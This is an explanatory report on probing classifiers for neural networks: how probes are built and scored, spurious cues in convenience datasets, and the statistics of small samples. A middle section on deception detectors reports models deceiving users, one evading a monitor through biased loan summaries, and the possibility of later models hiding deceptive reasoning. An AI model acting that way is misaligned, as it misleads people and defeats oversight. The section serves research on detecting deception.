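# Scarce labels, convenience samples and spurious cues in probing neural networks

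## What is a probe, and what is its score taken to show?

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the internal activity of a neural network to find out what information the network carries. The network might be a language model, which predicts the next word of a text, or a vision model, which sorts images. The probe predicts something else about the same input, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, whether a sentence is true, or whether the model's answer is honest. If the predictions are good, researchers commonly conclude that the network represents the property in question. Most of the problems with probing arise in drawing this conclusion, and many of them come from the examples used to train and test the probe.

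A neural network processes its input in layers. A language model first splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer then computes a list of numbers for each token, often several thousand numbers long. An activation is the list at one layer and one token position for a given input. It is a vector, a point in a space with one dimension for each number. People can't interpret an activation just by looking at it, and its individual numbers need not correspond to anything a person would recognise.

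*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced linear classifiers under the name "probes" and compared them to thermometers placed at many points in a network, which take readings without affecting it. Alain and Bengio fitted probes at successive depths of ResNet-50, an image classifier, to predict what each picture showed. The probes' error fell from 99 per cent on the raw input to 31 per cent at the last block of layers. Language researchers had begun fitting similar classifiers to word vectors in 2015, according to *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2022), a critical review of the method. Later probes have decoded word depth in a syntactic tree, the truthfulness of statements, and coordinates in space and time, as *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts.

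### How to make a probe

The procedure is short. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, provide a clean example of every step.

1. Choose a property. Li and Kim chose grammaticality, with the label 1 for a grammatical sentence and 0 for an ungrammatical one.
2. Collect labelled inputs. Many of their datasets hold 2,000 sentences arranged in minimal pairs, that is, pairs that differ in the property and in as little else as possible ("These dogs like to jump" against "These dogs likes to jump").
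3. Run the inputs through the frozen network. Its weights stay as they were, so nothing about the network adapts to the new task.
4. Store the activations at one layer and one position. Li and Kim took the last hidden layer and, as a rule, the punctuation mark that closes the sentence.
5. Fit a classifier to some of the stored activations and their labels, here 1,600 sentences picked at random.
6. Score the classifier on a held-out test set, the 400 sentences that played no part in the fitting.

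They repeated this 100 times with different random draws. They also fitted probes to the same sentences with shuffled labels, and counted a result as a success only if the probes fitted to the real labels beat these by at least five percentage points on average and the difference was statistically significant.

Each step involves a choice that can change the score. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) read activations over the end-of-sentence punctuation because activations over the final word sometimes clustered sentences ending in "China" together, whether true or false. Belinkov writes the score as a function of the probe, the network and the data used to train each. He adds that the effect of the probing dataset's size and composition is "not well studied".

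### Two linear probes

Most probes are linear: they multiply each number in the activation by a weight, add up the results and compare the sum with a threshold. Write *a* for the activation, *w* for the vector of weights and *w·a* for the weighted sum. Logistic regression turns the sum into a probability:

p = sigmoid(w·a + b), where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Here p is the estimated probability that the example is positive, and b is a constant that shifts the threshold. Fitting the probe means finding the w and b that make the training labels most probable. This problem is convex, so the search cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. The vector w is the probe's direction. Moving an activation along w raises p, and moving it at right angles to w leaves p unchanged.

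The other common probe needs no search at all. Average the activations of the positive examples, average those of the negative examples, and subtract:

w = mean(positive) − mean(negative).

Li and Kim used this difference of class means. They first subtracted the overall mean from every activation, so an example counts as positive when w·a is above zero.

The two methods can disagree on the same data, for a reason that Marks and Tegmark set out and that a toy case with invented numbers makes plain. Suppose an activation has only two numbers. Truth moves it by t along the first axis, where t is +1 for true sentences and −1 for false ones. A second feature, unrelated to truth, moves it along the diagonal by an amount s spread evenly between −3 and 3. The activation is then (t + s, s). The class means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the difference of means is (2, 0), which is exactly the direction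 in which truth moves the activation. As a classifier it is poor, since s outweighs t in a third of cases. Logistic regression settles on a multiple of (1, −1), which cancels s and makes no mistakes, but this direction lies 45 degrees away from the one along which truth acts. A good classifier and a good guess at how the network encodes something are therefore different goals, even before any fault in the data enters. (Multiplying the difference of means by the inverse of the covariance matrix within the classes corrects for such interference, and amounts to the much older method of linear discriminant analysis.)

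The gap in accuracy between logistic regression and the difference of means is often modest. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compared several probes on true and false statements and found logistic regression among the most accurate, with the difference of means reasonably close. Marks and Tegmark found the two about equally accurate, but the directions given by the difference of means had more influence on the model's output.

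### Accuracy and AUROC

Accuracy is the share of test examples that the probe classifies correctly. It depends on the threshold and on the mix of classes. If 95 of 100 transcripts are honest, labelling every transcript "honest" gives an accuracy of 95 per cent.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids both problems. It is the fraction of all pairs of one positive and one negative example in which the positive example scores higher, with ties counting half. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The rule that always answers "honest" gets 0.5. A probe that gives every true statement 0.8 and every false one 0.6 has an AUROC of 1, even though it calls every statement true when the threshold is 0.5. In the toy case above, the difference of means has an accuracy of 67 per cent and an AUROC of 0.78.

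A probe's score means little without a comparison. Belinkov imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. Researchers have compared such scores with the score from always guessing the most common label, with the scores of probes on an untrained copy of the network, and with scores on control tasks, which use arbitrary labels that a probe can only memorise.

### Convenience samples, artefacts and cues

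This report uses four terms for faults in data, which a school quiz can illustrate. A teacher wants to know how well fifteen-year-olds across the country understand fractions, and she gives a multiple-choice quiz to her own class. The class is a convenience sample because she chose it for being easy to get, and it may not resemble the pupils her conclusion is about. She words the right answers more carefully than the wrong ones, so the right answers are longer. This pattern is an artefact, a product of how she made the quiz. Length is now a cue, a feature that predicts the label (right or wrong) without being the property of interest, and a pupil who notices it can score well without understanding fractions. The link between length and correctness is a spurious correlation because it holds in this quiz but may not hold in one that another teacher wrote.

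Probing data behave in the same way. Marks and Tegmark used sentences of the form "The city of Paris is in France", some true and some false. Truth had a correlation of 0.85 with the log probability that the language model LLaMA-2-70B assigned to the text, so a probe could score well by detecting how probable a sentence is. When they inserted "not", the correlation changed to −0.63, because the model still assigns a high probability to "France" after "The city of Paris is not in".

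### Four claims from one score

Researchers and their readers take a high score on held-out examples to show at least four different things:

- these activations suffice to predict the label on this dataset;
- the network represents the property;
- the network uses the property in producing its output;
- the probe will detect the property in new data.

The score alone shows only how well the probe predicts the label on this dataset, with a margin of error that grows as the test set shrinks. The score also depends on how the researcher defined the label, so a low score does not prove that the information is missing. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy. Accuracy rose to 99 per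 cent when the researchers relabelled the same pieces as "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move.

To conclude that the network represents the property, one must assume that the dataset contains no other cue that the activations carry and that predicts the label about as well. If such a cue always occurs together with the property, no score on that dataset can show which of the two the probe is using. Lee and colleagues address this by defining a feature as linearly represented in a given model, at a given layer and over a given dataset, if a linear readout gets the error low enough. This definition makes the claim testable but limits it to the dataset, whereas most people who say that a network represents truth mean more than truth in one kind of sentence, such as sentences about cities.

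A probe's score can also depend little on what the network learned. Alain and Bengio probed an untrained image network on handwritten digits, and its random layers alone cut the probe's error from 8 to 2 per cent. What a linear probe shows about representation is still disputed in 2026. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) argue that almost any sufficiently wide network will pass a linear-probe test, including one with random weights. In their simulation, a linear probe recovered two hidden quantities almost perfectly from an untrained network about 100 units wide. They then predicted the activations from the quantities. The two quantities explained nearly all the variation in the activations of a network trained to output them with a penalty on large weights, but only about a fifth of it in the untrained network.

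The result was less stark with DINOv3, a real vision model. A probe explained 88 per cent of the variance in the positions of drawn figures, against at most 66 per cent for an untrained copy, so training contributed. Yet the positions explained only 18 per cent of the variance in the trained model's activations. Kutluozen and colleagues conclude that probe accuracy is "neither necessary nor sufficient evidence" for a linear representation. Their standard is demanding because it requires the probed quantities to dominate the activations, and they do not expect general-purpose networks to meet it. They also tested only vision models. Still, the untrained copy's score is a good reason to distrust any probe score reported without a comparison to an untrained network.

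Whether the network uses the property is a question about its output, which the probe never sees. To answer it researchers have to intervene. Elazar and colleagues, in *Amnesic Probing* (2020), removed a property from the activations and measured how much worse the model did at its own task. For a single probe direction the removal is a projection:

a′ = a − ((w·a) / (w·w)) w.

They found that a high probe score did not necessarily come with a large drop in performance. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports a clearer separation between probe score and output. Deleting the components that fed only the probe collapsed its score and mostly left the output unchanged, although in one of four comparisons a quarter of the outputs flipped. Deleting the components that fed only the output flipped it every time and barely changed the probe's score.

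Interventions also rest on assumptions about data. The direction must carry the property rather than a spurious cue, or the experiment removes the wrong thing. The property must also matter to the output on the test examples. Belinkov describes a 2018 experiment in which Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe to adjust a language model's activations for grammatical number. This made little difference on general text, but the model improved on sentences designed to test whether verbs agree with their subjects.

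Using a probe to detect a property in new data requires an assumption about distribution shift, the difference between the probe's training data and the new data. The assumption is that whatever the probe reads correlates with the property in the new data as it did in the training data. A probe that reads a cue will keep working wherever the cue persists, and a probe for something the network does represent can fail if the direction changes, so this assumption is not just a stronger form of the claim about representation. In LLaMA-2-13B, Marks and Tegmark found that true and false statements of the form "x is larger than y" separated along one direction, and those of the form "x is smaller than y" along the opposite one. A probe fitted to the first kind would tend to label true statements of the second kind false, and false ones true. In the larger LLaMA-2-70B, both kinds shared a direction.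 The usual held-out test set would not reveal the reversal, because it comes from the same source as the training data and contains the same kind of sentence.

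## Why are labelled examples scarce, and what do researchers use in their place?

Most researchers who use narrow training data do so because the labelled examples they would prefer are scarce. Such examples may be scarce because labels cost too much, because the event being labelled rarely happens, or because nobody can check whether a label is right.

Grammatical labels are the standard example of expensive labels, because only someone trained in linguistics can draw a parse tree, a diagram of how the words of a sentence belong together. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, point out that larger probing datasets are more reliable but expensive to collect. The amount of labelled data also varies by language. By their count, Universal Dependencies, a collection of grammatically annotated text in many languages, has about 128,000 training words for Finnish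 and 3,000 for Marathi.

Labelled examples are also scarce when the behaviour itself is rare. Suppose a language model deliberately disobeys its instructions in one conversation out of 100,000 (an invented figure). Someone would have to check about ten million conversations to find 100 examples. In practice, researchers provoke the behaviour instead, but provoked behaviour may differ from the kind that worries them.

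Some labels can't be checked because they depend on what the model believes or intends. For example, a false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes it is false, and an annotator with the whole transcript and unlimited time may still not know what the model believed. Labelling whether a model thinks it is being tested poses the same problem.

### Why nobody can label deception with confidence

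The fullest account of labels that nobody can check is *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, which Lewis Smith, Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind published in November 2025. They study strategic deception, which they define as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone to achieve some outcome. To test whether a probe or any other method detects it, researchers need examples they can confidently label deceptive or honest. Smith and his colleagues argue that the field lacks such examples, for three reasons.

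The first is that behaviour can mislead without being strategic. A stick insect fools predators with its body. An opossum plays dead in response to a threat, but by instinct. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet and then play in the garden, perhaps because it has learned that whining gets the door opened. Smith and colleagues call responses like the opossum's and the dog's conditioned deception. But a poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will come to believe, and would act differently if the opponent were likely to see through the bluff.

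Telling a reflex from a plan takes more than one transcript, because it depends on what would have happened in other circumstances. If the dog keeps whining at an owwho plainly doesn't believe it, the whining is more likely to be a learned habit. Researchers have fine-tuned a language model (trained it further on a narrow set of examples) to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice. The model probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything. In another experiment, a model learned to summarise loan applications more critically when the applicant came from a disfavoured country, which got past a monitor that penalised any mention of nationality. This could be a plan to conceal the bias or a habit of wording. Smith and colleagues expect it is a habit, because the training was so narrow, but say that only further investigation could settle it. The distinction matters for probes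 because a plan and a reflex may have little in common inside the network.

Role-play is the second source of doubt. Most chat models are honest by default, so researchers often put them in a story that calls for a lie. One prompt in MASK, a benchmark of honesty in language models, casts the model as a secret service agent guarding classified documents under the White House. Only the agent knows that there has been an incident. When the President asked whether the documents were secure, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro described its own upright posture and steady gaze, then gave its word that everything was safe. Under MASK's rules, this answer is dishonest because it contradicts the facts in the prompt. But writing dialogue for a lying character doesn't deceive anyone, and the stage directions suggest that Gemini was writing fiction.

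To test this, Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would expect such prompts in real use. The larger and newer models rated most of the MASK prompts unrealistic, and all but one model rated most groups of them far less plausible than prompts from real users. When asked to guess the job of a MASK prompt's writer, Gemini 2.5 Pro very often answered "AI safety researcher". These results are only suggestive, because asking whether a prompt is realistic may itself lead a model to judge it artificial. They don't establish whether Gemini had identified the scenario as artificial while it was answering the President.

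MASK can also label a dishonest answer as honest. In one of its scenarios, a church's AI assistant truthfully says that the staff know about a rodent problem, then invents a pest control firm and other reassuring details. MASK checks only the statement about whether the staff know, so it labels the answer honest. Such errors do less harm when MASK is used as designed, to compare how often different models lie, than when someone takes each label as the truth about one transcript.

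The third difficulty is that a prompt can change what a model believes instead of making it lie. Smith and colleagues gave Gemini a system prompt (standing instructions at the start of a conversation) saying that it was Qwen, another company's model. Gemini then called itself Qwen and was very hard to persuade otherwise. After a MASK prompt, Gemini almost always returned to its real identity when told "You can stop roleplaying now" and asked about itself. The same remark worked after the prompt "Pretend you are Qwen". Smith and colleagues infer that the plain statement had changed Gemini's belief, so a researcher who labelled "I am Qwen" as a lie would be mislabelling a sincere statement. Gemini may instead have been obeying the prompt, since an invitation to stop role-playing cancels an instruction to pretend more naturally than it cancels a flat statement of identity. The label "lie" would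 be doubtful in that case too.

An animal's beliefs are easier to infer than a language model's, because people can usually guess what the animal wants, such as food or safety, and then work out what it believes from what it does. Nobody knows what wants, if any, to attribute to a language model. In an ordinary conversation, a model also only makes statements, so if two of them conflict, there is no separate action to show which one it believes.

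### Five workarounds

Smith and colleagues consider five ways around these problems, and find all of them useful and none sufficient alone.

One substitute is to look for known falsehoods, which are statements the model believes to be false, whatever its purpose in making them. These are easier to elicit than strategic deception, and a method that caught them would help catch strategic lies. However, researchers still have to determine what the model believes. When it says something false, it may be mistaken, repeating a false answer reinforced in training, playing a part, or relying on a new belief it took from its prompt.

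Researchers also take labels from the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before answering. If a model writes that it intends to mislead the user, the label is clear, but if it deceives without writing anything of the kind, it is labelled "honest". Researchers therefore can't use these labels to tell whether a probe detects deception or only words about deception. Smith and colleagues accept that models in 2025 needed written reasoning for complicated deception, but they warn that later models may not need it or may disguise it.

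Researchers can also fine-tune a model to be dishonest in a known way. Ordinary fine-tuning shapes what the model does, and may produce only a reflex. A more elaborate method is to train the model on invented documents in which a false claim is true, in the hope of planting a belief that the model can later lie about. This works for some claims and fails for others, especially implausible ones. To check whether it worked, researchers have to use the same methods as for any other belief. If they then train the model to hide the belief, they can no longer check just by asking the model about it.

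A fourth approach is to study models during tasks where they run programs or use tools, because their actions can contradict what they say. These cases are often harder to label than invented ones because they have more possible explanations. In 2025, Smith and colleagues thought it quite possible that current models did not deceive strategically in natural settings. They still considered studying models this way among the most promising directions, because a model pursuing a goal over many steps gives more evidence of its beliefs than a single reply does.

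Lastly, a detector trained on simple deception might generalise to strategic deception. Smith and colleagues don't claim that it would fail. They argue that nobody can test it without examples of strategic deception, and that a developer would want such a test before doing anything disruptive, such as pausing a deployment, in response to the detector's alarm.

They therefore criticise the available tests of detectors but leave open whether a detector could work. They also propose a test that needs no label for any single statement. Two equally capable models play a game that rewards lying, and only one of them has the detector. If that player wins clearly more than half of the games, the detector is useful. The detector could still rely on a spurious cue, though. In Werewolf, a party game in which a few players are secretly werewolves, whether a player should lie depends largely on their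 role, so a detector could help just by recognising the role.

### Seven substitutes

When researchers can't get the data they want, they substitute data that is easier to get. Each common substitute saves a particular kind of effort but tends to introduce an artefact.

Researchers can reuse an annotated corpus such as Universal Dependencies, taking its part-of-speech tags as probe labels with almost no extra work. But many words, such as the determiner "the", nearly always have the same tag, so a probe can do well by memorizing the usual tag for each word.

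**Automatically labelled sentences.** Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single vector*, built ten probing tasks that are now part of the SentEval suite. They took sentences of 5 to 28 words from a corpus of books and used a parser, a program that analyses sentence structure, to label them for the tasks that needed grammatical labels. Each task had 100,000 sentences for training, 10,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing.

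Labelling sentences with a parser introduces errors. One of the researchers checked 200 test sentences for each of the five tasks that relied on the parser, and found that 84 to 88 per cent of the labels were correct, depending on the task. For the tense of the main verb, 85 per cent were correct. A probe that identified the true tense every time would therefore score about 85 per cent, and could score higher only by reproducing some of the parser's mistakes.

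The tense task also contains a cue, even though Conneau and colleagues let no target verb form appear in both the training and the test sentences. In 95.2 per cent of the test sentences, the tense of the main verb is also the most common tense in the sentence. A classifier that used only word statistics reached 77.7 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, because it could infer the main verb's tense from the other verbs. Conneau and colleagues regard this as the normal redundancy of language and not as a confound. That is reasonable if the question is whether the activations carry information about tense, but the cue is a problem if the question is whether the network has identified the main verb.

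Some researchers use a program to generate sentences by filling templates with words. BLiMP, a set of minimal pairs for English grammar, was made this way, as were Marks and Tegmark's sentences about cities and countries. Templates can produce as many examples as researchers need, with labels that are correct by construction. But the sentences repeat a few patterns and a limited vocabulary, and they can contain spurious cues. In the city sentences, for example, the probability of the text correlated with truth.

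To study whether a model can tell a test from real use, researchers need examples of both, which they can take from public datasets. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) examines a typical pairing. The test prompts came from MMLU (exam questions), ARC (science questions) and GSM8K (arithmetic problems), and the real-use prompts came from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations between people and a chatbot. The two sources look different whether or not the model can tell a test from real use, because test questions follow rigid layouts, such as four options marked A to D. The test prompts were also longer, with a median of 248 characters against 113. Devbunova removed the difference in length by sampling, which left 1,076 prompts of each kind, but the difference in layout is harder to remove.

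Researchers can get labelled examples by prompting a model to role-play. In a benchmark like MASK, one paragraph of instructions is enough to make a usually honest model say something false, and researchers can label the statement using the facts in the prompt. But if the dishonest examples come from dramatic fictional scenarios and the honest ones from ordinary requests, a probe may learn to recognise drama instead of dishonesty.

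**Text written by a language model.** A model can write thousands of prompts or conversations on request, including kinds that rarely occur naturally. But the text also contains patterns that come from the model. Devbunova used DeepSeek-V3 to rewrite ShareGPT requests in the layout of exam questions, and some of the rewrites already included the answer. Removing these leaks changed the share of multiple-choice rewrites that the probe classed as test prompts by at least 24 percentage points.

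Vision researchers often use Broden, which Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) describe in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*. It merges five existing image collections under 1,197 labels, from colours and textures to objects and scenes. People had already outlined most of the objects pixel by pixel, and a program added the names of colours. The average number of images per label ranges from 38 for scenes to 59,250 for colours.

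The choice of images in such collections can change the conclusion. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, remark that researchers have chosen data almost entirely by which labels were available. They explained the same network twice, using two parts of Broden: ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images). Of 123 units in the network, 60 received very different labels. One was labelled a pool table detector with ADE20k and a horse detector with Pascal.

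Ramaswamy and colleagues also fitted a direction for each of 32 concepts on each set of images. The directions predicted their concepts reasonably well, with an average AUROC above 0.85, but the two directions for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only 0.078, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The researchers suspect that the make-up of the collections is responsible. Dogs, for example, appear in 12.0 per cent of the Pascal images and 0.5 per cent of those in ADE20k. A probe's direction depends on everything else that varies in its training data, so the low similarity doesn't prove that either probe missed its concept. It does mean that a direction found using only one collection can't be treated as the only direction for that concept.

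### How large the common datasets are

Zhu and colleagues surveyed the sizes of well-known suites for probing language models. The table shows the smallest and largest tasks they list, counting training and test examples together.

| Suite | What it tests | Smallest task | Largest task |
|---|---|---|---|
| SentEval | properties of sentences, such as tense | 120,000 | 120,000 |
| Universal Dependencies | parts of speech | about 4,000 words (Marathi) | about 160,000 words (Finnish) |
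| BLiMP | grammatical acceptability | 2,000 pairs | 9,000 pairs |
| oLMpics | reasoning, such as comparing ages | 1,284 | 5,909 |
| LAMA | factual knowledge | 305 | 20,006 |
| CAT | common sense | 183 | 2,021 |

The dataset sizes reflect how easy the labels were to get more than how many examples the question needs. A parser can label 120,000 sentences automatically. The Winograd Schema Challenge, whose puzzles about what a pronoun refers to must be written by hand, contributes 283 examples to CAT. Adding more examples doesn't remove a spurious cue if all of them contain it.

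### The case for convenience samples

The best argument for these substitutes is that they make a first test possible. Smith and colleagues criticise MASK and a similar benchmark, but they also call them "extremely natural first steps" and say that their own analysis drew heavily on them. Public data also let other people find the faults. Ramaswamy and colleagues could compare two parts of Broden because both were public and already labelled. Smith and colleagues could question MASK's labels because they could read its scenarios.

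A negative result on easy data is also informative. If a probe can't separate true sentences about cities from false ones, even with thousands of balanced examples and the probability of the text as an extra clue, there is little reason to expect the same kind of probe to succeed on legal contracts. Failures on convenient data are in one respect easier to interpret than successes, because a spurious cue can make a success misleading but will seldom cause a failure when the test data come from the same source as the training data.

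This reasoning assumes that the easy examples contain the property. Anyone can check this for the city sentences with an atlas, but for deception the assumption is in dispute. A probe that detected strategic deception perfectly might give no signal when a model plays a secret agent in a story. If so, failing on MASK would not show that the probe is flawed.

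## What can a small sample prove?

Chance can mislead a researcher who has only a few hundred labelled examples, even if every label is right and the data contain no spurious cues. Suppose she has 200 statements, half of them true, and trains a linear probe on activations of 4,096 numbers each, a common size in language models. The probe may well classify all 200 training statements correctly, but it could have done the same if she had labelled them at random.

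### Fitting any labels at all

The probe has 4,096 weights. It classifies every training statement correctly if w·a equals +1 for each true statement and −1 for each false one, which gives 200 equations in 4,096 unknowns. As long as no activation is a weighted sum of the others, the equations have a solution whatever the labels are.

The usual reference for what happens as the examples become more numerous is Cover (1965), in *Geometrical and Statistical Properties of Systems of Linear Inequalities*. Take N points in d dimensions. There are 2^N ways to label them with two classes, and a linear boundary through the origin can produce

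C(N, d) = 2 × the sum of (N − 1 choose k) for k from 0 to d − 1

of these labellings. The points must be in general position, which means that any d or fewer of them are linearly independent. A threshold that the probe can adjust counts as one extra dimension.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof. Start with N labelled points that a boundary separates, and add one more point. If some separating boundary passes exactly through the new point, a tiny shift of that boundary puts the point in either class, so the old labelling gives rise to two new ones. Otherwise it gives rise to only one. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one dimension, so C(N, d − 1) of the old labellings count double. Hence C(N + 1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d − 1), and repeating this step leads to the formula. (The count itself is older. Cover (1964), in *Classification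 and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, traces the argument to the nineteenth-century mathematician Ludwig Schläfli.)

For example, the four corners of a square can be given two labels in 16 ways. A straight line with a free threshold has d = 3, so it can produce 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of these labellings. In the other two, diagonally opposite corners have the same label and adjacent corners have different labels.

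If N is no larger than d, the sum includes every term and C(N, d) = 2^N, so a linear probe can fit all labellings. At N = 2d it can fit exactly half of them. When d is large, the fraction it can fit falls abruptly around this point. With 4,096 dimensions, a linear probe can fit almost every labelling of 7,500 examples and almost none of 9,000. Perfect training accuracy on 200 examples is therefore no evidence that the labels are related to the activations. Perfect training accuracy on the 100,000 training sentences of a SentEval task would be strong evidence that they are, though a spurious cue could still explain the relation.

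General position is a mild condition. Cover notes that random points satisfy it with probability one if their distribution gives no single boundary surface a positive probability. Two copies of one sentence with different labels would violate it, since no probe can separate identical activations.

In the 1964 report, Cover also asked how many training examples it takes to determine the class of a new point. He called the point ambiguous if some boundaries that fit the training labels put it in one class and some put it in the other. When all separable labellings are equally likely, the probability of ambiguity is C(N, d) / C(N, d + 1). For large d, this stays close to 1 until N reaches 2d, then falls roughly as 1 / (N/d − 1). Half of new points are ambiguous when there are three times as many examples as dimensions. The share falls to a tenth at eleven times as many, which is about 45,000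 examples in 4,096 dimensions.

Probes trained on a few hundred examples often do much better than this suggests. Cover assumed arbitrary labels and explicitly left out two things that help in practice: examples of the same category tend to bunch together, and training methods tend to put the boundary midway between the classes. A small training set can therefore produce a good probe, but a held-out test set is needed to show that it has.

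### The margin of error in a test score

Suppose the researcher tests her probe on 100 new statements and it gets 80 right. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n independent items is

√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04.

A 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, here about 8 points, so it runs from 72 to 88 per cent. (The method behind such an interval captures the true accuracy in about 95 of 100 repetitions.)

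A test set of 100 statements is enough to rule out guessing. If the set is balanced, a probe that guessed would get 80 or more right less than once in a billion tries. But 100 statements are too few to show whether a probe that gets 80 right is better than one that gets 75 per cent, or whether it would meet a requirement of 85 per cent. The margin of error shrinks with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many examples. At an accuracy of 80 per cent, the margin is 5.8 points for the 183 examples in the smallest task of the CAT suite, 3.9 for 400 examples, and 0.8 for the 10,000 test sentences of a SentEval task.

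The formula fails when the probe makes no mistakes, because it gives a margin of zero. A better calculation finds the highest true error rate at which a run without errors would still have a 5 per cent chance. For 20 correct answers out of 20, that rate is about 14 per cent, and for 50 out of 50 it is about 6 per cent. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a detector raises a false alarm in fewer than one in a thousand honest conversations requires about 3,000 such conversations without a false alarm.

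AUROC also has a margin of error, which depends mostly on the number of examples in the rarer class. By a common approximation, an AUROC of 0.8 on 100 transcripts has a 95 per cent margin of about 0.09 if 50 are deceptive, but about 0.24 if only five are. In the second case, the interval runs from 0.56 to the maximum of 1. For a rare behaviour, the total number of transcripts is a poor guide to the score's precision.

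All of these intervals treat the probe as fixed. With a different 200 training statements, the researcher would have trained a different probe and perhaps obtained a noticeably different score. She can estimate this variation by retraining on different random draws, as Li and Kim did 100 times.

A low score from a small training set is hard to interpret for a similar reason. The information may be missing from the activations, or the probe may have had too few examples to find it. Only scores at several training sizes can help to distinguish the two.

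### Statements from the same template

The standard error above assumes that test items are independent, but sentences from the same template rarely are. If a probe handles "The city of Paris is in France" correctly, it will probably also handle "The city of Rome is in Italy".

Survey statisticians face the same difficulty when they interview several people in each household, and they correct for it with the design effect:

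design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Here m is the number of items in each group and ρ is the correlation between two items in the same group. For a probe, ρ measures how strongly success on one statement is correlated with success on another from the same template. The formula comes from the variance of a group's total, which is the sum of m terms for the single items and m(m − 1) terms for the pairs, with each pair term ρ times as large as a single-item term.

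Suppose 200 test statements come from 10 templates, 20 from each, and the intraclass correlation ρ is 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5, so the effective sample size is 200 / 10.5, or about 19. At an accuracy of 80 per cent, the margin of error is then about 18 points, compared with 5.5 if all 200 statements are treated as independent.

Generating more statements from the same templates barely increases the effective sample. With 2,000 statements from each template, the researcher would have 20,000 statements and an effective sample of just under 20. But 200 statements spread over 100 templates, two from each, would have an effective sample of 133.

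The value of 0.5 is only an illustration, and ten templates are too few to estimate ρ well. A simple alternative is to compute the accuracy on each template and calculate the interval from those ten accuracies, so that it reflects how much they differ. Measuring how well the probe does on new templates also requires keeping whole templates out of training. If the same templates appear in the training and test sets, the test measures accuracy on new fillings of templates the probe has already been trained on. A dataset with only one template, such as one made up entirely of city sentences, can't be used to estimate how much accuracy varies between templates.

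Minimal pairs can make a probe's accuracy vary less than it would with unrelated sentences. A probe that ignores grammar will give "These dogs like to jump" and "These dogs likes to jump" nearly the same score, so it tends to get exactly one of them right. This makes the correlation within pairs negative. Treating the pair as the unit of analysis accounts for the correlation, whether it is negative or positive.

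### Picking the best layer

Researchers can fit a probe at each layer of a 32-layer model, and they often report the layer with the highest score. If they choose that layer by its score on the test set, they inflate the reported score.

Suppose there is nothing to find, so each probe performs at chance on 100 balanced test items. Each accuracy then has a mean of 50 per cent and a standard deviation of 5 points. A single probe's score of 59 per cent or more would be significant at the 5 per cent level in a one-sided test. But with 32 independent layers, the chance that at least one reaches 59 per cent is about 77 per cent. The highest of the 32 scores is on average about 2.07 standard deviations above the mean, or just over 60 per cent.

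Each layer mostly passes on what it received and adds a little, so real layers are not independent and the expected maximum is lower than 60 per cent. If the 32 layers behaved like four independent ones, it would be about 55 per cent, and if they were all identical it would be 50. But researchers often choose more than the layer. Trying 32 layers with five token positions and three kinds of probe gives 480 combinations, and the best of 480 independent guesses would average about 65 per cent.

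Picking the best layer inflates the score even when the probes work. If every layer had a true accuracy of 80 per cent and the layers were independent, the best score on 100 items would average about 88 per cent.

The remedy is to choose the layer on a separate validation set and use the test set once, for the chosen layer. With 200 labelled examples, a third set leaves noticeably fewer for training and testing. The researcher can instead repeat the whole procedure with shuffled labels, including the choice of the best layer, and see how high the best score gets by chance. This shows whether the best layer's score on the real labels beats chance, but choosing the best layer still inflates that score.

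### How many examples does a comparison need?

Many probing studies compare two scores, for example to find out which of two networks makes a verb's tense easier to read. Zhu and colleagues proposed a way to estimate how much data such a comparison needs.

1. Run a pilot study. Fit both probes on a small dataset and record their scores, R₁ and R₂.
2. If the scores are very close, say half a point apart, consider that there may be no difference to detect. Repeated small pilots, or different splits of the same data, can help to decide.
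3. Otherwise, take half the gap between the scores and calculate how many training examples would keep each probe's error of estimation below that. If neither score can move by more than half the gap, their order cannot reverse.
4. Add validation and test sets. Zhu and colleagues made each a quarter of the size of the training set, so the total is 1.5 times the training set.

The third step uses a generalisation bound. This is a guarantee that, with high probability, the classifier that does best on n training examples comes within some distance B of the best classifier of its kind. Zhu and colleagues used a textbook version for a finite number F of possible classifiers:

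B = √(2 ln(2F / δ) / n),

where δ is the probability that the guarantee fails, which they set at one in 100 million. For activations with 4,096 numbers, they calculated an error of at most 0.039 with 65,536 training examples, and a requirement of 40,000 examples for an error of 0.05.

They then checked the recommended sizes by experiment. McNemar's test compares two classifiers on the same test items and uses only the items on which exactly one of them is right. If x is the number that only the first gets right and y the number that only the second gets right, the statistic is

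χ² = (x − y)² / (x + y),

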